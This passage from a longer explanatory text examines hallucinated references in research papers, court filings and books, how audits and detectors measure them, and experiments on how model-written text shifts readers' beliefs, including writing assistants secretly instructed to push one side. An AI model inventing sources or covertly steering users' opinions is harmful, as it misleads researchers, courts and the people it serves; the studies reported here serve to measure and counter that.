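An article that doesn't exist can collect citations, because many authors copy references without looking up the works. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who edits a journal, noticed that a submitted manuscript cited a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", which was credited to him but which he had never written (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). Tay (2025) reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the academic search engine Google Scholar listed 43 citations of the same article.

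An invented reference usually starts with a model, and an author pastes it into a manuscript. If reviewers and editors miss it, Google Scholar may create an entry for the nonexistent work from the reference alone. Another author or model can then find the entry and cite it. Researchers have measured the first steps much better than this last one, which determines whether the error compounds.

### How models compose references

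A model that answers from its weights does not look references up, so it can combine researchers who work on a subject with a journal that covers it and a title that nobody has used. For *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that did not match a real work ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a range of 11% to 57% for ten models.

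Models cite famous papers most accurately. According to *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a model reproduces a paper's details almost word for word once the paper has about 1,000 citations. In the test by Xu and colleagues, models invented 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. The models had not seen most papers from 2025 in training. Models are therefore least reliable for recent and little-cited work, which authors are most likely to need help finding.

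Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. Only 51% of the entries were correct in every field. Some had a single wrong detail, such as a page number. In others, the authors, title and venue were all wrong, so the entry described a different work.

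### Invented works and altered ones

Many faulty references fall between a real paper cited with a minor error, such as a wrong page number, and a complete fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations*, a February 2027 conference paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues, describes a reference that gives the correct title, venue and identifier of a paper about AI and programming but credits it to three prominent researchers who did not write it. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues classed as hallucinated, 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author.

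In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) calls a reference "chimeric" if it mixes real and invented parts. One example has the correct preprint number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper on language models, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title.

How a study treats these mixtures can greatly change its result. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and false authors passed. They found 11 papers with invalid references at the USENIX Security conference over six years. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counted references whose author lists were substantially wrong. It found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty of the conference's 2025 papers, which would be about 22 papers.

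### How common they are

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used a model to set aside websites and other non-academic sources, extracted the remaining titles again, and searched Google Scholar for any that were still unmatched.

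Because some real works are missing from every database, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. To reach that total, they projected the last months of the year and assumed that ordinary matching errors stayed constant.

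The rise was steepest from mid-2024. It was greater in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in papers by small teams and authors with few earlier publications. This pattern is evidence that language models are a major cause, although it does not show where any particular reference came from.

Other teams checked suspicious references one by one. Xu and colleagues examined eight conferences on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. It found 20 papers with invented references in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Of the 275, 154 were at EMNLP, or 3.7% of all papers at that conference.

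In medicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

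The table puts the results on a common scale. Several of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Papers examined | Papers affected | References affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, several fields | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points | 0.21% to 1.91% (August 2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million, biomedical | 0.11% overall, 0.36% in early 2026 | 0.004% |
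| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, AI and security | 1.07% overall, 1.61% in 2025 | 0.03% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language processing | 1.65% overall, 2.59% in 2025 | At least 0.04% |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225, computing education | 0.27% overall, 2.3% at one 2026 conference | 0.03% |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language model research | 8% | 0.14% |

A tiny share of references can affect a noticeable share of papers. If a fraction r of references are invented, and they are spread at random, the share of papers with at least one among m references is

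1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If r is 0.1% and each paper has 40 references, about 4% of papers will contain at least one fabricated reference. For İlter's surveys, which had about 180 references each, the formula gives 23%, but only 8% were affected because 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers.

The two biomedical estimates differ widely in size, although both teams date the sharpest rise to mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues found that one paper in 458 was affected in 2025. They checked an average of 39 references per paper and found an average of 1.4 fabricated ones per affected paper, which works out to about 0.008% of references. The August 2025 estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive is more than thirty times as high. Topaz and colleagues left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper has no such identifier of its own. They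 also tested how often their positive findings were right, but not how many fabrications they missed. The figure from Zhao and colleagues could be too high if real but poorly indexed sources became more common after 2022.

Some of these errors are older than chatbots. Xu and colleagues found that between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers they checked for each year from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, a category that includes real works cited under wrong titles. The rate rose to 1.61% in 2025, so errors at the earlier rate would account for roughly half of it. In computing education, by contrast, Denny and colleagues could confirm hallucinated references only in papers from 2025 and 2026. The number at the field's largest conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year. They searched by hand for only 464 suspicious references out of 113,588, so they may have missed others.

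### When the detector invents the problem

Automated checks raise many false alarms because nearly all references are real. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a problem in only 295 of the 2,950 papers their software flagged. The share confirmed was 5% for papers with one suspicious reference and 77% for those with at least four, because software rarely misreads several references in the same paper.

İlter's first audit, in January 2026, shows what can happen without that manual step. It reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and it had mistaken parts of tables for references. When a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit with the papers' source files, and the fabricated share fell to 0.14%. None of the 939 references flagged the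 first time was fabricated, and nine of the 13 that were fabricated came from papers in which the first audit had found no references.

### Why publication does not stop them

Reviewers seldom look up a whole reference list. Of 30 reviewers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. Among all 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after publication.

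Screening on preprint servers helps a little. The manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate among those they accepted. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past moderators. Editors can also cite invented references in their own writing, as Retraction Watch reported in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*.

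Corrections are rare. At the time of the medical audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

Invented references also distort who gets credit. Zhao and colleagues matched some invented references to real researchers, who had on average 69% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If models suggested many of those references, authors who rely on models may overlook little-known work even when every reference is real.

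### How often somebody cites them again

Invented references would multiply through copying alone only if each one led, on average, to at least one more. This average is the R used earlier for copies of an error, and none of these audits measured it. Measuring it would require following a sample of newly invented references for several years and finding out where each author who later cited one got it. In November 2026, İlter still described the copying of chimeric references as an open question.

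Invented references do spread by copying. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a paper supposedly presented at ACL in 2024. The paper does not exist, yet at least two papers cite it. The University of Eastern Finland reports, without giving numbers, that other articles have cited some of the fabricated medical references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence on a treatment.

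The best-documented chain involves a real paper cited under the wrong title. Sixteen papers in the collection studied by Xu and colleagues cite AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, under the same incorrect title, and Google Scholar shows 220 citations of that version. The error probably came from OpenReview, a website where many conferences handle their reviews, whose "cite" button supplied the wrong title. One faulty record can therefore reach many authors who never copied from each other.

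Most of the invalid references in that collection spread much less. The ten most repeated titles account for 48 of the 739, and every other title appeared at most twice. This suggests that a few errors spread widely while most are hardly copied, but it is weak evidence about R because the collection covers only eight conferences and references invented in 2025 had little time to be cited.

Repetition does not prove copying either, because models can invent the same work more than once. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of Williamson's phantom article. The study covers 137 papers and attributes such references to predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates, which could come from copying or from models inventing the same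 reference twice. Tay adds that some papers citing the phantom are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots may not explain every case.

People have spread invented references without AI. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) traces a made-up article that had been cited almost 400 times by that year.

Zhao and colleagues also found a steep rise since 2024 in Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. These entries make further copying easier. They can also make the audit undercount invented works, because it treats a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing it. An invented work that spread far enough would no longer be counted. More authors using models could explain the rising totals so far, even if nobody copied an invented reference.

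### Courts, books and quotations

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case cited in court. *Scientific slop* points out that an invented case is usually detectable because the law is a closed and well-indexed collection, whereas an invented scientific finding may not be. Lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings. In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database had recorded more than 700 court decisions dealing with hallucinated material, though it can include only filings in which somebody noticed the problem.

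Invented cases have made it into at least one court ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The error came to light when the wife appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. If she had accepted the order, the two cases would have stayed in the court record.

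Books often get less outside checking than court filings or journal articles. In 2025, reporters checked 18 of the 46 references in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a textbook from the academic publisher Springer Nature, and found that two-thirds of those 18 did not exist or had substantial errors.

Invented quotations are harder to catch because no index lists everything a person has said. Readers can compare a quotation from a published document with the original. Such a comparison exposed a made-up quotation from a court judgment in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee. The only reliable way to check a quotation from an interview may be to find a recording or ask the person quoted.

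### What checks can catch

A good reference check starts with an identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article. Software retrieves the registered record and compares its title and authors with the reference. If there is no identifier, the software searches for the title in several databases and then on the web. In one scan, Russinovich and colleagues did this for about four cents per paper. At that price, checking all 5,287 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, would cost a little over $200.

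A reference can be wrong even if its identifier works. In İlter's Self-Refine example, the number is correct and would seem to confirm the reference. Comparing authors works only if the software has found the right paper, and İlter's automated comparison flagged just two of nine chimeric references. The databases also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society. In 229 cases, the printed reference was right and the ACM's copy of it was wrong.

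A language model is unreliable as the final check on whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, which on average classified only 38% of references correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%. In the Dutch investigation described in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, Veerbeek (2026) let a model clear a suspicious reference as genuine, but only a person could conclude that a work did not exist.

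Reference errors are easier to prevent than to find afterwards. When Rao and Callison-Burch had software fetch the official record for each paper and asked the models to correct their entries from it, the share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%. Some academic search tools never let the model write the reference at all. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one.

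None of this shows that a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider citing real papers for claims they don't support more common than inventing titles, and harder to detect. In Zyskind's tests, models cited real papers but were usually wrong when they claimed that those papers had already answered a research question. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* argues that checking should move on to whether the source supports the claim, which requires a person or reliable software to read the source.

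### What publishers now require

Rules have become stricter during 2026. arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper shows clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. The ACM's policy allows retraction when an author's use of AI damages the integrity of a paper, and one of its education journals can reject a paper without review for fabricated references. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that another journal forbids authors to resubmit a paper if it has found fabricated references in it. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that some cases could count as misconduct under US federal rules.

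Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an author may have taken the reference in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission and let them correct any errors. Authors would probably accept this, since 70% of researchers in the survey by Xu and colleagues strongly supported automated checks when a paper is submitted, and only 3% opposed them.

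## What readers come to believe and write down again

Software that checks a paper for invented references can't check what the author remembers. For an error to return through human memory, a person has to read it, believe it and write it down. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

### How many people read model output

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About a quarter of adults use them every day, about four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

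More people read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the same survey, 60% said they read them, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read them, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. An error in a summary can therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot.

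These figures measure reading, not belief. Three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots make them less informed. But someone who believed a false answer would also feel better informed.

### From reading a claim to believing it

People tend to find a statement more credible after encountering it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Statements that reappeared in every session gained credibility, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

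The effect could matter for claims that chatbots mention without endorsing. In Liu's experiment with returned articles, more of the final articles contained the false claim, but fewer seemed to endorse it. If repetition alone makes a claim more believable, articles that introduce a falsehood with "some say" could help it spread even when no article asserts it.

Corrections often leave part of a false belief in place. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause. A chatbot that simply stops repeating a false claim may therefore do little for people who have already read it.

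Neither experiment used AI text. Readers often can't tell who or what wrote a page, so they probably remember a model's claims much as they remember anyone else's, but that is an inference from older research.

### How model prose affects trust

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a version for each participant, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their full draft. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very little, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

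About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative, and the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Writers who had sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded sure gained fewer than three. The models removed much of the hesitation that can warn readers not to rely on a claim.

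In a follow-up, 802 readers each received 20 pence per round and decided how much of it to entrust to a paragraph's author, who could return some of the money. On average, they entrusted 1.56 pence more when a model had written the paragraph. In another test, with 7,996 readers, model-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones on a 100-point scale.

The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI version had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this little. But the models changed weak writing the most, so some of that advantage may come from comparing polished prose with poor prose. The paragraphs also expressed opinions, so the study doesn't show that readers believe a false fact more readily when a model has written it.

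Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues roughly halved the exaggeration by generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's position. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version then fell from 59% to 49%, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use the method.

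### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media. These participants saw the suggestions as they typed and could accept them word by word.

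Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the assistant's position in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect on what people wrote was about 0.5, but the effect on their later opinions was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The posts moved further towards the model's view than the writers' opinions did, so anyone who later read the posts or trained a model on them would get an exaggerated picture of what the writers believed.

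The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it remained among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, tested the effect again with 2,582 people across two experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested arguments for standardised testing. In the second, GPT-4's suggestions favoured one side on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*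 (Dolan, 2026).

The new design addressed two weaknesses of the earlier study. In the first experiment, the researchers gave another group the same arguments as a list to read before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the live suggestions, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole change. The researchers also recorded participants' opinions weeks before the second experiment, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

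Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither experiment measured whether the change lasted.

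Other research suggests that some effects of talking to chatbots do last. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which some persuasive effects remained weeks later. It also describes one by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed how people divided a budget, even when the bias went against their own party.

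### When nobody tells the model to take sides

In both studies of writing assistants, the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, and its influence may be much weaker.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared the two situations by having American voters discuss a policy issue with a model that, in some conversations, was instructed to argue one side. Across all conversations, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The instructions accounted for this shift, as models instructed to argue a side moved people over 10 points further than the others. Models without those instructions had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would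 matter.

That is strong evidence that ordinary chatbots are not steadily moving voters towards the chatbots' political leanings, at least through single conversations. It is less informative about factual errors, since a person who resists an argument about policy may still accept a date or a dosage without checking it.

Ordinary assistants can still change what people publish. Röttger and colleagues gave their models no instruction to exaggerate, but the paragraphs came out more extreme, and most writers approved them unedited. A model's slant can therefore be published under a person's name even if that person's beliefs stay the same.

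Evidence on gender stereotypes is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a German study in which neither an assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias, as expected if the assistant had no bias to pass on. It also cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which co-written stories remained stereotypical, presumably because of the human writers, even though the model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

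### From biased people to a biased machine and back

Bias can grow as it passes from people to a machine and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, showing each group for half a second. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

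The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were unreliable. When a program can't predict individual answers well, it can improve its score by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by changing the training labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random except for the same tilt, the network's output was "more sad" every time.

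Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with it, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Their answers had become more biased than the human answers that trained the network, though less biased than the network's.

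In a human-only version, a second group of people learned from the first group's answers, and a third group saw the second group's. The bias did not grow. To find out why the network had more influence, Glickman and Sharot also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline, in percentage points |
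| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | An AI | 6.4 |
| Network | A person | 3.9 |
| People | An AI | 2.5 |
| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network's answers had more influence than a person's, partly because they were more consistently biased and partly because participants gave more weight to an AI. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% when a person did.

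Two other experiments tested whether the effect extends beyond faces. In one, people judged what share of the dots on a screen were moving right. An algorithm's estimates were 25 percentage points too high, and people's own estimates rose by about two points. In the other, 85% of the pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

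People may continue to repeat an AI's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a simulated medical task in which people who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its errors when they worked alone.

None of these experiments completed a second round of the loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the more biased answers or settle how long the bias lasts. Their network learned only from one group's unreliable judgements, whereas a language model learns from many sources, some of which contradict the bias.

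### The lock-in hypothesis

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such loops already make each generation of language models more biased than the last. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge because models learn it from people who learned it from models.

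Their theory describes one model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new observation with random error. The model combines the users' current beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own observations. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the model earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, pass the result back to the model, and count it again.

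How much this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the model's, where 1 means full trust. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of the old evidence by

G = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, G is 0.81, and after 20 trips the echo of an old observation fades to about 1.5% of its original strength. New observations keep arriving, so the group converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.11, G is 1.21, and after 20 trips the echo is about 45 times as strong as the original. The earliest observations, including their random errors, then outweigh everything people see later. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to miss the true value whenever G is above 1.

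In this result, missing the true value means only that the final estimate is not exactly right. The size of the error depends on chance errors in the early observations, which partly cancel when there are many users.

The threshold is also easy to cross only because the model adds up its users' evidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, so that each of 100 users counted for a hundredth, G would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the model's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each person's view less weight as a group grows. They also leave open how the loop would be affected by fact-checking and by abilities that models gain without learning from people.

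Their simulation used text instead of equations. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, played people with opinions from a Reddit forum on subjects such as whether population decline is good. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions for the group. On all four subjects, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and saw no new evidence. They were also copies of the same model, so they may have converged on its built-in tendencies, as chains of models do, rather than as human users would.

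Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the ideas in the users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. If people learn from models that learned from people, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. This happened at all three version changes for which they had data.

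Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. A new version can also change what people use a chatbot for, and what they ask about is not the same as what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety fell.

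Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for the influence of language models in forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors was 0.77 on average, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people, so someone who consulted all three models would often get the same mistake from each.

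Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them.

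The timing weakens the test further. Spiro took the first forecast after 1 February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's release, and compared it with answers from models that did not exist at the time of the forecast. The result gives little reason to think that experts had adopted the models' errors, but it can't show whether ordinary users did so over the following years.

### Why borrowed words do not prove borrowed beliefs

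The words people pick up from language models are easier to see than the beliefs they pick up. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. A later version of the study found a similar rise in podcasts, where people are less likely to read from a script.

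Using the word "delve" doesn't mean a speaker has adopted any claim about the world. The word may have come from a chatbot, a colleague who uses one, or a script that a chatbot polished. Even when a model has supplied whole sentences, the ideas may be the writer's own. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of the writer changed about half as much when models improved or rewrote a finished paragraph as when models had only a rating or notes to work from.

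Some borrowed wording does carry a claim. In the bushfire experiment, the phrase "arrests for arson" was enough to teach a model a false story even when the correct number appeared beside it, and a reader might draw the same conclusion. A better test for borrowed beliefs would therefore look for specific claims or framings and ask people what they think after they have stopped using the model.

People's beliefs can also change when they borrow none of a model's words, as happened to participants in the autocomplete experiment who accepted no suggestions. Counting the words ChatGPT uses unusually often would miss these changes.

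### When chatbots correct false beliefs

Chatbots can persuade people to give up false beliefs as well as adopt them. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk more than 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

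A more recent experiment produced similar corrections on economic policy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a subject on which they disagreed with most academic economists. The model had instructions to persuade them while remaining truthful, and it persuaded people across subjects and political parties.

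Accurate systems also improved judgement in simpler tasks. In the experiment with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that character descriptions from GPT-3.5 could strengthen people's gender stereotypes or reverse them, depending on whether the descriptions fit the stereotypes or went against them.

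These corrections depended on the model being right, and in both persuasion experiments the researchers had told it what to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when instructed to give a lot of information, and that greater persuasiveness could come with lower factual accuracy.

People do not accept everything a chatbot writes. Even in the experiment with faces, participants kept their own answer two-thirds of the time when they disagreed with the network. Participants in the social media experiment who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Many Americans avoid chatbots, and most of the non-users in Pew's survey gave possible inaccuracies as a reason.

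Distrust can block corrections as well as errors. In the experiment on economic policy, ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had first read that it might be biased against their party. Warnings about biased autocomplete didn't reduce its influence. One possible reason is that people can recognize and reject an open argument, while a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence feels like their own thinking. The warnings also differed, since only participants in the ChatGPT experiment read that the model might be biased against their side.

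## Who keeps supplying first-hand knowledge

In the experiments on recursive training, the remedies that worked all brought in something from outside the training loop, such as new human text, saved older text, or a check against the facts. That outside knowledge exists because people find things out first-hand, as when a programmer tests a fix or a reporter calls the town hall. People who can ask a chatbot instead have less reason to do so. If they then publish the chatbot's answer in their own words, developers may mistake it for fresh data, although it contains nothing new about the world.

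### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a puzzle about copying. Suppose the best way to behave changes from time to time. Some people find out for themselves what works now, which takes effort. Others copy somebody, which takes no effort, but they are right only if that person was right and nothing has changed since.

When copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have found things out for themselves, so they get nearly the same knowledge without the work. Copying therefore spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be old, and their advantage shrinks until they do only as well as people who find things out for themselves. Those people are no better off than before, so the population as a whole has gained nothing from copying.

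Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated this with 1,000 agents in a world with a 1% chance of changing at each step. The agents' average score for knowing the current best behaviour was 0.58, whether they could only learn for themselves or could also copy each other. The researchers then added an AI system that took on the population's average knowledge after each step and made it freely available. The score stayed the same, even when learning from the AI took less effort or was more reliable than learning from other agents.

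Human culture has been useful, so the paradox is mainly a sign that such simple models leave something out. According to *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (2023), two early suggestions for what was missing, copying the most successful people and copying only those who had found out for themselves, did not solve the paradox.

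### When a correct copy goes out of date

The loss of rare words in earlier experiments came from imperfect copying of a world that stayed the same. Rogers' copiers can go wrong even if they copy perfectly. Le combines both problems in one formula for q(t), the share of facts that generation t of a model has right:

q(t + 1) = f + (1 − f) × s × (1 − u) × q(t)

Here f is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, s is the chance that copied text passes it on intact, and u is the chance that the fact changes between generations. If fresh data do not supply the fact, the next model has it right only if the previous model did, the copy is good and the fact is still true. Over many generations, the share settles at

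f / (1 − (1 − f) × s × (1 − u))

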